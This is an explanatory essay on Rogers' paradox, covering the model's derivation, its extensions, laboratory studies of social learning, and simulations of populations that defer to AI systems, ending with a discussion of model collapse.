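# Rogers' Paradox and the Loss of Independent Human Judgment When Most People Defer to AI

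## Rogers' model: why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

Rogers' paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and habits change as people learn from one another. In the model, members of a population can either find things out for themselves, which takes effort, or copy somebody else, which takes none. Copying spreads because it is easier, and in the simplest model it keeps spreading until the average member is exactly as well off as before anyone copied. The anthropologist Alan Rogers derived the result in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) to settle an argument about genes and culture. It has drawn new attention because people now ask AI systems many questions that they would once have had to work out themselves. A population that mostly asks could end up knowing more or less than before, and the model shows how such a change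 might not make it correspondingly better or worse off.

### Learning, copying and deferring

Individual learning means finding something out from the world oneself, which takes time or effort or involves risk. Social learning, or copying, means adopting a belief or behaviour from someone else, which is usually quicker, easier or safer. In Rogers' example, a rat that samples unfamiliar food learns individually and occasionally poisons itself, while a rat that eats only what its elders eat runs less risk but cannot make use of new foods.

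Asking an AI system is also a form of social learning, as Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) argue in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. Developers train language models on nearly everything people have put on the web, so what the models contain about the world comes largely from observations that people made and wrote down. Someone who takes an answer from a model is therefore copying the population indirectly. This description fits less well when a system can test ideas for itself, a case that Rogers' model leaves out.

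Deference, a narrower term, means adopting an advisor's answer in place of one's own judgment. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) contrasts two views of how far it should go. In the view he calls AI preemptionism, a reliable system's output replaces the user's own reasons. He prefers the total evidence view, in which the output is one more reason for the user to weigh. The argument for replacement is that if an advisor is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasons will tend to lower your accuracy. Lange answers that users of an opaque system get few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that show when a human expert is failing. He thinks people should defer by default, but not when, for instance, the question lies outside the system's validated domain or they have evidence that the system probably did not consider.

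The copiers in Rogers' model defer in the strongest sense, since they have no reasons of their own to weigh. The model adds to the philosophical debate the point that an advisor's track record depends on how many other people defer.

Deference can be perfectly sensible, but one way it goes wrong is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when it is mistaken or to miss a problem that the system fails to flag. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. She had 80 students do a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid that they knew to be imperfect. On six events that the aid failed to announce, the students who had it missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although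 they knew that the gauges in front of them were always accurate. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An aid can raise average performance while making people worse at catching its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both experts and novices when they had to handle several tasks at once, and found that simple practice does not eliminate it.

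### The snerdwump

When Rogers wrote, social scientists were arguing over sociobiology, the attempt to explain human social behaviour by natural selection. Its critics often argued that any biological constraints on culture are too weak to matter, so models of genetic evolution can explain little about human behaviour. Its defenders replied that if culture tended to reduce people's reproductive success, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for it. Behaviour should therefore promote fitness, whether people inherit it or learn it from each other. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson named this the "argument from natural origins".

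Both camps presented their premises as general truths about culture or evolution. A single counterexample, even an imaginary animal, is enough to disprove a general claim, so Rogers invented one. The snerdwump, a name he took from his colleague Henry Harpending, is a species with a rudimentary culture that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps study the environment, at some loss of fitness, and then do what suits it. Others copy the behaviour of a member of the previous generation, their "cultural parent". Genes determine whether a snerdwump studies or copies, and natural selection favours whichever type leaves more offspring.

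Copying evolves among snerdwumps without raising their average fitness, which defeats the simple form of the argument from natural origins. The critics' premise also fails, because snerdwump behaviour always depends at least partly on the environment, and it tracks the environment closely when learning for oneself is nearly as efficient as copying.

Rogers' paper became famous for finding that copying, once common, does nothing for a population's average fitness, even though it spares individuals the effort and risk of learning for themselves. Someone who watches which mushrooms her neighbours eat, for example, need not risk poisoning herself. Several researchers had argued that copying makes humans adaptable for this reason, and Henrich and McElreath (2003) describe how the finding overturned that belief in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. Ecologists knew a similar pattern from birds,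 some of which search for food while others follow them and eat what they find, and few people would expect the followers to make the flock better fed.

Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, point out that the result is "not inherently paradoxical" and only appears to conflict with the fact that culture has helped our species spread and multiply. Rogers did not deny that fact. He concluded that if human culture is adaptive, some feature missing from his model must make it so.

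### The model step by step

The derivation is easiest in a simplified version, close to the one in *Model 18*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. Being right about the current state of the world is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0. In each generation the world changes with probability *u*, and a change makes every earlier answer wrong.

A learner pays a cost *c* and is always right. The learner's payoff is therefore 1 − *c*, whatever anyone else does.

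A copier takes the answer of a random member of the last generation. Copying is perfectly accurate, so an answer becomes wrong only when the world changes. If a share *q* of the last generation was right, the copier is right with probability (1 − *u*)*q*, because the person copied must have been right and the world must not have changed since. Copying deducts nothing from the payoff, so this probability is also the copier's payoff.

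Now let a share *p* of the population copy. The learners, 1 − *p* of the population, are all right, and the copiers are right with probability (1 − *u*)*q*. The share correct in the new generation is

*q*(new) = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *u*)*q*.

If *p* stays put, the share correct settles at the level that reproduces itself:

*q* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

More copiers mean a lower *q*, and so a lower payoff for each copier. Copying gains ground as long as (1 − *u*)*q* exceeds 1 − *c* and loses ground when it falls short. It stops spreading where the two are equal, and solving for *p* gives

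*p* = (*c* − *u*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers derived the same formula differently. He traced each copied answer back to the individual who originally learned it and worked out how likely it was that the world had not changed since then. His version also allows for a penalty on copying, which is zero here.

If *u* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3, the world changes once in ten generations on average, and learning reduces the benefit of being right by 30%. The first copier copies the previous generation, who were all learners and all right at the time. Its expected net benefit is 0.90, compared with 0.70 for a learner, so others have good reason to copy too. The table shows what happens as more of them do.

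| Share who copy | Share correct | A copier earns | A learner earns | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 (the first one) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 97% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 78% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.70 (the first one) | 0 |

Copying spreads until 74% of the population copies. Above that share, copiers do worse than learners, so people drift back to learning. Copiers do better when the share is lower, so the population returns to 74% after any disturbance. The average payoff at that point is 0.70, the same as at the start.

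As copying spreads, average payoff rises to a peak of about 0.76, when slightly under half the people copy, and then falls until the gain is gone. This happens because learners get nothing for the answers that others copy from them. Someone who gives up learning when half the population copies gains 0.12, but she also removes a source of fresh answers, and the small losses to everyone who copies add up to more than her gain. Economists would call the uncompensated benefit that learners provide a learning externality. Copied answers also get older as copying spreads. The first copier's answer is one generation old, but when 74% of people copy, the average copied answer is almost four generations old, because most copiers have copied other copiers.

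The paradox depends on *u*, the rate at which the world changes. If *u* is larger than *c*, copying never gets started, because answers go out of date too fast for copiers to make up the loss by skipping learning. If the world never changes, the paradox disappears. When *Model 18* sets *u* to zero, copiers take over almost completely and average payoff rises well above that of learners, because old answers stay correct and a few early learners can supply everyone.

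### Payoff can hold steady while knowledge falls

The second column of the table shows that the share of the population that is right falls from 100% before anyone copies to 78% when copying stops spreading. Retellings of the paradox usually leave this out and discuss only the payoff.

At the start, everyone is right and spends 0.30 in effort on learning, which leaves a net benefit of 0.70. At the end, 78% are right, but only 26% learn for themselves, so the average effort falls to about 0.08 and the net benefit is again 0.70. The population has lost 22 points of correctness and saved the same amount in effort. Whether this is harmless depends on who needs the answers. If being right matters only to the person who holds the belief, and *c* accurately measures that person's effort in learning, nobody has lost anything. If other people rely on those beliefs, as patients rely on a doctor's,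 the loss of correctness falls partly on people who saved no effort.

At equilibrium, the share behaving correctly is *q* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *u*). Rogers gives the same expression, with an added term for the cost of copying, and calls it his main result. In his version it measures the correlation between behaviour and environment. His snerdwumps face only two possible states of the world, so an out-of-date behaviour still suits the present half the time by luck. With the numbers used here, 89% of them would behave correctly, a smaller drop from 100% than in the simplified version.

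Surprisingly, as long as the world changes at all, slower change leads to fewer correct beliefs at equilibrium. When *u* drops from 0.1 to 0.01, copying becomes so attractive that 98% of people do it, and the share who are correct falls to 71%. Rogers used this result to predict where traditions should fit their surroundings poorly. The best choice of food can change quickly, so foragers should learn for themselves and choose well. Hunting techniques are easy to copy and slow to go out of date, so most hunters should copy, and their techniques may match local conditions only loosely.

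As copying spreads, the proportion of people who find things out for themselves also falls, from everyone to about a quarter, and mistakes stop being independent of one another. Learners in this model make no mistakes, and a copier is wrong only when the world has changed since somebody learned the answer. One change therefore makes every copier wrong at once. With 74% copying, the share correct drops to 26% in the generation of the change, then recovers to 45%, 59% and 70% if the world stays still. The figure of 78% is an average over these drops and recoveries. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) uses a version of the model in which knowledge consists of many separate facts that change at different times. In that version, about a fifth of all beliefs are out of date at any moment, and the share correct doesn't collapse in any single generation.

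Knowledge falls even when learners make mistakes. In the standard settings of *Model 18*, learners find the right answer only half the time, learning carries a penalty of 0.2, and the world changes once in ten generations. At equilibrium, the model's equations give a population of 83% copiers. The average payoff is the same as in a population without copiers, but the share of people with the right answer falls from 50% to 33%.

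Whether copying lowers the share of people who are right depends on how the cost of learning enters the model. In the simulations by Collins and colleagues, the cost reduces a learner's chance of being right instead of being subtracted from the benefit of being right. With a 5% cost, a learner who would otherwise succeed with probability 0.66 succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. Copying then spreads until a copier's chance of being right is also 0.627, so everybody has the same chance as when everybody learned. The simulations count only individuals who survive the round, and those who are right survive with probability 0.93, so the share correct is 0.58 with or without copying. Because payoff and knowledge are the same quantity in these simulations, neither falls.

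Both set-ups reproduce Rogers' paradox, but they describe different situations. If finding out takes an afternoon that a person could spend on something else, the lost time is separate from whether the answer is right, and people can be as well off as before while knowing less. If the drawback of finding out is that people often fail, the version by Collins and colleagues is the better guide. Much real inquiry takes time and also often fails, so it is more natural to expect some loss of correct belief, though the model cannot be used to estimate how much.

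### What the result leaves open

Rogers' model does not imply that copying leaves a population *worse* off than it was before. A copier whose payoff falls below 1 − *c* can always go back to learning and get 1 − *c*, so the average payoff can settle below that level only if something hinders the switch back.

Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied only their eight nearest neighbours and their offspring settled next door, copying could spread even while it pushed average fitness below that of a population of learners. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford, explains that copiers do best where they border on learners, because they get fresh information there without having to learn it themselves. So a patch of copiers can advance at its edges while those in its interior do badly. Under other settings of the same model, copying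 raised average fitness. Rogers' result, in which copying leaves average fitness exactly where it was, therefore depends on a well-mixed population, where anyone may copy anyone.

In other respects the result is robust. Henrich and McElreath report that Boyd and Richerson tried more complicated models, in which copiers can recognise learners and prefer to copy them, copying introduces errors, and there are more than two behaviours to choose from. Copying still did not make the population fitter.

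The result depends more on other assumptions. Every individual in the model is either a learner or a copier for life, although real animals and people do both. Copiers also keep whatever they get without checking it. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) dropped both assumptions by letting individuals copy first and learn for themselves if the copy proves unsatisfactory. This usually raises fitness above that of pure learners.

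The model also assumes that learning is equally burdensome for everyone. Le shows that the strict conclusion, that nobody gains, depends on this assumption. When the burden varies, people who find learning especially burdensome do better by copying than they could by learning for themselves.

Copiers in the model draw on earlier answers and pass them on without improving them. Rogers wrote that the value of what snerdwumps hand down "does not accumulate; it decays". An AI system that only repeats what people have written fits this description well. One that can establish new facts is more like a learner that many people can consult at the same time.

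The last assumption, which is easy to overlook because it is unstated, is that people who have copied for years can go back to learning for themselves at any time, as easily and successfully as before. The lower limit on average payoff depends on this assumption, and so does the steady quarter of the population whose learning keeps everyone else's answers from going out of date.

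## When copying does raise a population's knowledge: models and laboratory groups

Average payoff in Rogers' model always returns to 1 − *c*, the payoff of a learner, so raising the average requires raising learners' payoff.

Boyd and Richerson argued in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that the paradox holds whenever the only benefit of copying is that the copier avoids the effort of learning. Copying can help a population, they concluded, if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate (summarised in Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, 2017). For example, starting from a neighbour's bread recipe makes learning easier because the baker has to experiment only if the loaf fails. Looking at what the neighbours plant makes learning more accurate for a farmer whose own trial of a new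 seed gave an unclear result.

Changes that affect only the copiers do not change the average payoff. In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, Kameda and Nakanishi (2003) consider copiers who look at several people and follow the majority instead of imitating one person at random. This changes copiers' payoff at any given share of copying. But a learner who ignores everyone else still earns 1 − *c*, so the population settles at a different mix of learners and copiers with the same average payoff.

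### Copying first and checking the copy

Enquist and colleagues proposed a strategy called critical social learning. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the copied answer works, and learns individually only if it doesn't. Critical learners therefore spend less effort on individual learning, because they do it less often.

Suppose everyone does this in the example from the last section, where the world changes with probability *u* = 0.1 and learning lowers a person's payoff by *c* = 0.3. Suppose also that checking is free and never mistaken. Everyone then ends each generation with the right answer, so a copy fails only if the world has changed since, which happens one time in ten. The average payoff is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, instead of 0.70. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.05, the average is 0.92. In both cases 100% of people are correct, compared with 78% in Rogers'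 equilibrium.

However, the population does less learning than in Rogers' equilibrium, where 26% of people learn in every generation. Nobody learns while the world stays the same, and everybody has to learn at once when it changes. The population keeps its knowledge only if people can still find things out for themselves after an average of nine generations in which nobody did. If knowledge consists of many facts that change at different times, as in Le's version of the model, people stay in practice because about a tenth of their copies fail in every generation.

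When checking takes time or effort, people may be tempted to leave it to others. If everyone else checks, a person who copies blindly is right 90% of the time and loses nothing to checking, so her payoff is 0.90. A checker who loses 0.05 does better, with 0.92, but one who loses 0.10 does worse, with 0.87. Once a check takes away more than 0.07, blind copiers begin to spread, and outdated answers survive with them. Blind copying stops spreading when bad answers are common enough to make checking worthwhile again.

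That point is easy to work out. If a copy is right with probability *x*, a blind copier earns *x*. A checker pays *k* for the check and, when the copy fails, *c* for learning, and so earns 1 − *k* − *c*(1 − *x*). The two are equal when *x* = 1 − *k*/(1 − *c*), which gives these results for *u* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3:

| Cost of a check | Share who copy blindly | Share correct | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
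| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 95% | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 87% | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 72% | 79% | 0.71 |
| 0.21 or more | 74% | 78% | 0.70 |

In the last row, no checkers remain, so the population consists only of blind copiers and learners and is back at Rogers' equilibrium. The penalty for learning is 0.30 in this example, so checking stops helping well before its own penalty gets that high.

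The check also has to be reliable. If a free check catches only half of the failed copies, 91% of people are right and the average payoff is 0.88, even though everybody checks. Rendell and colleagues explicitly assume that individuals can tell an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. This is reasonable for a key that does not turn or a loaf that does not rise, but less so for a diagnosis or an investment, where a bad answer can look like a good one for years.

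In the model by Enquist and colleagues, individual learning sometimes fails and copying sometimes introduces errors. Critical social learning always does better than blind copying. It is also evolutionarily stable under most conditions, meaning that no other strategy can spread against it while rare. The exceptions are when copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference. In the version that Rendell and colleagues simulated, copying and individual learning both reduce fitness but the check itself does not, so blind copiers cannot gain from skipping it as they do in the table.

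A conditional social learner reverses the steps, trying to find the answer alone and copying only if that fails. This makes learning more accurate instead of reducing the fitness lost to it. When answers are simply right or wrong, both orders give the same chance of finding the right one, so the better order is the one that loses less fitness. The formulas in Rendell and colleagues imply that copying first is better when the fitness lost by learning, multiplied by the chance that a copy is right, exceeds the fitness lost by copying, multiplied by the chance that learning succeeds. Copying first is usually better because copying usually takes much less fitness than learning. Learning first does better where conditions differ from place to place, because a neighbour's answer is then more often wrong for the person who copies it.

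*Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* extends Rogers' model to a more complex environment and to individuals with limited cognitive resources. Copying also raises average fitness in this model, through individuals who learn both by copying and on their own, and who can specialise.

### Why the solutions do not always work

Even where copying raises the average payoff, people may copy more than is good for the group. Nakayama and colleagues modelled agents who look for the one good option among many, which turns bad from time to time. An agent without the good option either searches for it or copies it from someone who has it, and chooses how often to do each. With ten agents, a 30% chance that a search succeeds and an 80% chance that copying does, their formulas imply that agents who only search have the good option 60% of the time. When each agent picks the mix that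 is best for itself, agents copy in 71% of their attempts and have the good option 64% of the time. The group would do best if they copied in only 48% of attempts, when they would have the good option 67% of the time. The learning externality therefore remains even when the paradox no longer holds. Payoff in this model is the chance of having the right answer, so average payoff and the share of agents who are correct rise together.

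The outcome was even worse in Rendell and colleagues' grid simulation, where blind copying could lower average fitness, mainly because offspring settled next to their parents. When individuals copied only their neighbours but their offspring could settle anywhere, the results matched those of a well-mixed population. When offspring stayed close, the copiers around a new learner used its information and outbred it, so learners could not re-establish themselves. In a version where survival depended on fitness, the population shrank, and under some settings it died out.

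Critical learners avoided this trap because local copying and settlement barely affected how well they did. The collapse also depends on individuals inheriting their way of learning. A learner who appears among copiers with outdated knowledge does better than those copiers did before, so a person who could see that everyone around her was out of date would gain by starting to learn. People who can choose how to learn are therefore less exposed to this collapse than the simulated individuals, provided they notice the problem.

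Copying without checking the result can even be the best strategy when learning on one's own is hard, there are few possible behaviours and most of them work fairly well. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as possible cases, because a novice may struggle to invent a pleasing design but can choose among many that others already liked.

#### Knowledge that people improve step by step

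In the models so far, an answer is right, wrong or close to right. But much human knowledge grows through successive improvements. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, use the axe as an example. A rock can serve as a simple axe, but sharpening it, drilling a hole and fitting a handle each make it more useful and make the process harder to copy. In their model, each step has a chance of success, copiers can lose steps through error, and all knowledge becomes worthless whenever the environment changes.

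Rogers' paradox reappeared when the population consisted of pure learners and pure copiers. Copiers could pass steps on or lose them but never add any. Critical learners raised the average only under some conditions, because they now had to decide when a copied tool was good enough. If every further step is worth as much as the last, selection keeps raising the standard for "good enough" until people try to improve everything they copy. Critical learning then becomes a different strategy, which Ehn and Laland call individual refinement.

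If each further step is worth less than the one before, a standard can be stable, but it is lower than what is best for the group. In one example, the best standard for an individual is three steps, while average payoff is highest if everyone insists on six. Someone who continues past the third step does the extra work herself, but much of the benefit goes to people who copy her later. With a standard of one step, critical learning does not solve the paradox.

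Critical learners also tend to stay at the standard they set, because those who copy a good enough tool don't try to improve it. Often fewer of them get beyond that level than in a population where everyone learns alone, even if their average payoff is higher. Refiners, who copy first and then always try to improve the result, built up the most knowledge over the generations. Conditional learners solved the paradox but could not build on earlier generations' knowledge, because each of them began from nothing.

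#### Copying from the old or from people like oneself

Generations do not overlap in Rogers' model. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, added age classes and found that the population's fitness still equalled that of its individual learners, so the paradox remained. But the population's knowledge could still rise. In one simulation, individual learning succeeded half the time, and individuals with the right behaviour had a 93% chance of surviving each period, compared with 85% for the rest. Older individuals were more often right than younger ones because many who were wrong had died, and the young could copy the survivors.

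Copying spread to 98% of this population on average. After the environment changed, the population recovered slowly because so few of its members were learning. If the environment then stayed the same for long enough, nearly everyone ended up right, compared with little more than half in a population of learners. Deffner and McElreath chose settings that kept population growth about the same across these comparisons, so the share of people who were right could rise without any gain in fitness, the reverse of what happens in Rogers' equilibrium. The mechanism requires that mistakes remove the people who make them, so it should work for beliefs about poisonous plants but not for the many false beliefs that do not harm the people who hold them.

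In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026) model copiers who choose whom to copy by a visible sign of group membership, such as age. If members of a copier's own group are more likely to know what works in the copier's circumstances, copying them gives better results. In the basic model, copying can then replace individual learning entirely and leave the population better off than if everyone learned for themselves. The paradox returns when copiers lose more fitness as copying becomes more common. Copying then spreads past the point where average fitness is highest and stops spreading only when copiers do no better than learners.

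One reason Pérez Velilla and Smaldino give for such a growing disadvantage is that copiers displace the learners who track a changing environment. The equations of their basic model leave out environmental change, which causes the paradox, so copied knowledge never goes out of date. This is partly why copying avoids the paradox in that model.

### What groups of people do

Kameda and Nakanishi tested Rogers' result directly with 300 students at a Japanese university. Each student played 60 rounds of a computer game in which a rabbit hid in one of two nests and switched nests in 20% of the rounds. A correct guess earned 30 yen. Players could consult a search machine, which on its own led to correct guesses 67% of the time. Each use cost 15 yen in one version of the game and was free in the other. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw, for free, what three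 other members had guessed in the previous round. Players never learned where the rabbit had been, but every five rounds they saw their total earnings, and those in groups saw everyone's.

When searching cost money, group members searched less often than lone players, and the gap widened as the game went on. The groups still earned more on average and were about as accurate, whereas Rogers' model would predict equal earnings and fewer correct guesses in the groups. Groups may have been slightly more accurate than lone players when searching was free, but the effect of price on this difference in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.062).

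Kameda and Nakanishi attribute the difference to how people use what they find out. A learner in Rogers' model ignores everyone else. A student who had paid for a search and received an unclear signal could look at what the others had guessed, so copying made her learning more accurate, as in the second of Boyd and Richerson's conditions. In computer simulations of individuals with this flexibility, the group's advantage held over a broad range of settings. When the search cost was about 5% of the benefit of being right, fewer than 5% of the individuals searched, whereas all of them searched when copying was impossible. Average fitness was nevertheless higher with copying.

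The higher earnings in the experiment are weaker evidence than they seem, because a search cost a lone player more than it earned on average. A player who searched in every round could expect 0.67 × 30 − 15, or about 5 yen a round, while one who guessed at random could expect 15. A search also helped with later guesses, since the rabbit usually stayed put, but even so it added only about 13 yen to a lone player's expected earnings and cost 15. A group could therefore earn more just by searching less. The accuracy result is more informative, because the groups did about as well as the lone players with fewer searches. The objection about earnings does not apply to the simulations, where searching carried only a small penalty.

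An earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 2002, used the same game to study behaviour within groups. Members who paid to search and members who relied on their searches coexisted at a stable ratio, as Rogers' model predicts. The 2002 study did not compare the groups with lone players. Together, the two studies support Rogers' prediction that some people will leave the searching to others, but not his prediction that the group will lose the whole benefit of copying as a result.

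*Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning* (McElreath, Lubell and colleagues, 2005) examined how people use each other's choices. Participants chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. They paid no separate fee to learn, since they learned by trying an option and seeing what it paid. Some worked alone, some could see one other person's choices, and some could see several people's choices. The researchers compared mathematical models of possible strategies with what participants did. They found evidence that some people followed the majority and others did not, which is a more varied population than one of pure learners and pure copiers.

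Miu and colleagues studied a much richer task in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020). They analysed online programming contests in which a computer scored the entries and entrants could read and reuse each other's code. Progress came mainly from entrants who were willing both to copy and to innovate, rather than from habitual copiers or those who worked only on their own ideas. The flexible entrants resemble Ehn and Laland's refiners. The contests had no comparison group of people working alone, so the results cannot show how much the open code contributed.

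Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, argue that Rogers' paradox results from modelling individuals too simply. People can work out what someone intended, tell a deliberate demonstration from an accident, and learn from a person whose goals differ from their own. They can also combine one useful part of a solution with something they already know. Wu and colleagues add that people don't always use these abilities and may fall back on quicker judgements to save effort. So the experiments don't support the view that people are blind copiers, but they don't rule out blind copying, particularly where thinking about an answer takes much more effort than accepting it.

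Selective copying does not by itself keep people's judgments independent, because people who can all see the same good solution may all stop looking for others. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups tried to find the best combination of ingredients for a virtual remedy. Small, partially connected groups maintained a greater diversity of solutions and found effective new combinations more readily than fully connected groups.

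### Solutions that came from a machine

In two studies, Brinkmann and colleagues tested what happens when one of the sources people copy is an algorithm. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) used chains of participants solving a planning puzzle, each of whom could learn from the previous participant's solution. In some chains, an algorithm replaced one of the people. Its biases differed from theirs, so it could find good solutions they tended to miss. The people directly after the algorithm did better than they otherwise would have, but the advantage soon disappeared further down the chain, apparently because people drifted back to the kind of solution that came naturally to them.

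In *Experimental evidence for the propagation and preservation of machine discoveries in human populations* (2025), Brinkmann and colleagues found that a machine's strategy persisted in a human population when three conditions held: people could not easily find it themselves, they could learn it, and it had a clear advantage over what they already did. Under these conditions, participants understood the strategy and passed it on.

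The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether people learn the machine's method or only see its answers. People who understand a method can keep using it without the machine and apply it to new puzzles. This makes the machine a source of new knowledge, which copiers in Rogers' model never are. Neither study tests the other half of Rogers' problem, whether people notice when a strategy has gone out of date, because the kind of puzzle never changed and a good strategy stayed good throughout.

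### From a group of six to a society

These experiments show that people can combine copying with learning in ways that Rogers left out, and that free-riding need not destroy the benefit. But the experimental conditions made this easy. Players in the rabbit game could compare their earnings with the rest of the group's every five rounds, and programmers in the contests received scores for their entries, so both could easily check how well they were doing. The table above suggests that the benefit shrinks as checking gets harder, and people get no such feedback on many of the questions a society depends on.

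In the laboratory, the ability to learn also stays intact. The search machine in the rabbit game worked as well in round 60 as in round 1, however rarely a player had used it. An hour-long session cannot show how years of relying on others affect people's skill at finding things out, or what happens to that skill in a generation that never had to acquire it.

Larger populations fall further short of what they could achieve, and the model by Nakayama and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much. With the settings used earlier, ten agents at equilibrium search as much as about three agents who always search and never copy, though the group would do best with about five. For a million agents, the same formulas still give the equivalent of only about three full-time searchers at equilibrium, while the best number is about 2,300. In that population, 67% have the good option at equilibrium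 and 80% could have it, a gap of 13 percentage points, compared with 3 in the group of ten. The exact figures depend on the generous assumption that everyone can start copying as soon as one agent has found the answer. More generally, the gap grows because a person who searches in a group of ten gets back a noticeable part of the benefit, while in a population of a million almost all of it goes to other people.

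## Models of a population that can ask an AI

In the models so far, people copy a neighbour or a few members of their group. But a whole population can consult an AI system at once, and the system has learned from that population. In the simplest simulations, adding such a system does not change how many people end up right, even though it makes a discovery that one person writes down available to everybody.

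### An AI that knows what people know

Collins and colleagues reported these simulations in a January 2025 preprint and published the journal version in 2026. A population of 1,000 individuals lives in a world that changes with probability 0.01 at each step. An individual can learn alone, which succeeds with probability 0.627, or ask an AI, which takes no effort. At the end of each step, the AI is updated to match the population's average, so if 58% of people are right, its answers are right 58% of the time. People who are right survive more often, and newcomers nearly always inherit a survivor's way of learning, so the more successful way spreads.

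The share of people who are right settles at 0.58 with or without the AI. It stays there when people can also copy each other, and when copying a person becomes harder or less reliable than asking the AI. An AI that reflects the average passes on existing answers without adding new ones, so it works like one more person to copy.

Collins and colleagues then tried two similar-sounding remedies. One withholds the AI whenever it is less likely to be right than a person learning alone, as an interface might hide suggestions on topics where a system performs badly. People then rely on the AI much less, but the share who are right does not change. Withholding the AI only blocks a choice that was already less successful than learning alone, and it doesn't help learners succeed more often.

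The other remedy lets people see the AI's answer, reject it if it is wrong, and then find out for themselves. This is critical social learning with an AI in place of the person copied. If the AI is right 58% of the time, someone who does this ends up right with probability 1 − 0.42 × 0.373, or about 0.84. The AI then improves too, because it reflects a better-informed population. In the simulations, the equilibrium rose at all three rates of change tested (probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 per step), though the remedy helped less when the world changed very fast.

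Withholding relies on the AI's average record, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. A person who rejects an answer knows something about it that the AI did not. The simulated people get this knowledge without effort and are never mistaken, which is a strong assumption. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Collins and colleagues cite, requires that people be able to disregard or override certain AI systems. In the simulations, overriding the AI is useful only because people can always tell when to do it.

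#### How the AI itself learns

Developers do not update their systems continuously, so the simulations also varied how often the AI took on the population's average. Updating the AI more often made little difference beyond a certain frequency. When updates were too rare, fewer people were right, especially in faster-changing worlds. Everyone in this test checked the AI's answers, so checking did not fully make up for an outdated source.

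The AI can also learn from the world directly, as a coding system does when it runs a program to see whether it works. When this learning needed few resources and usually succeeded, many more people were right, whether or not they checked. The paradox no longer holds in this case, because the AI is itself a learner. When the learning needed few resources but often failed, the AI still used it frequently and passed on the mistakes, so fewer people were right unless they checked.

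People could escape this harm by learning alone again, but in these simulations they probably do so slowly, because a way of learning spreads or disappears only as individuals die and others replace them.

#### Choosing among several AI systems

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, gave the same kind of population three AI systems. One reflected the people who had copied in the previous step, another reflected those who had learned alone, and the third reflected everybody. Individuals could also copy their ten nearest neighbours. An orchestrator program tracked how well each source was doing and assigned each individual the best one available. The share of individuals who were right settled at 0.578 without the orchestrator and reached 0.926 with it.

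That is close to the maximum, because only 93% of those who are right survive each step. An AI that reflects an average cannot lift people much above that average, so the orchestrator was probably sending people to neighbours who already had the right answer. In real life, the hard part is identifying those neighbours.

The world in this simulation also hardly changes. With a 0.0001 probability of change per step and 4,000 steps per run, about two in three runs would contain no change. So the result shows that good directions can spread a right answer through a population, but it is little evidence about keeping answers up to date, which is the problem behind Rogers' paradox. The same paper reports a user study in which people could hand maths questions to an AI or another person. The participants did not learn from one another over time, so the study does not test the population model.

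### When models learn from models

The AI in these simulations learns from what people currently do. Language models learn from text instead, and other models now write some of that text. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models.

How serious model collapse is depends partly on how it is defined. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers, ranging from a catastrophic rise in errors to the disappearance of rare content. Many prominent papers assume that developers delete all their data after each round and train the next model only on the last one's output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic and argue that ordinary practice avoids the most alarming outcomes, but they take the loss of rare content seriously.

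Keeping old data makes model collapse much easier to avoid. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyses maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting a model to data, when synthetic data are added to the original data. Under standard assumptions, a series of models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. When those assumptions fail, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly.

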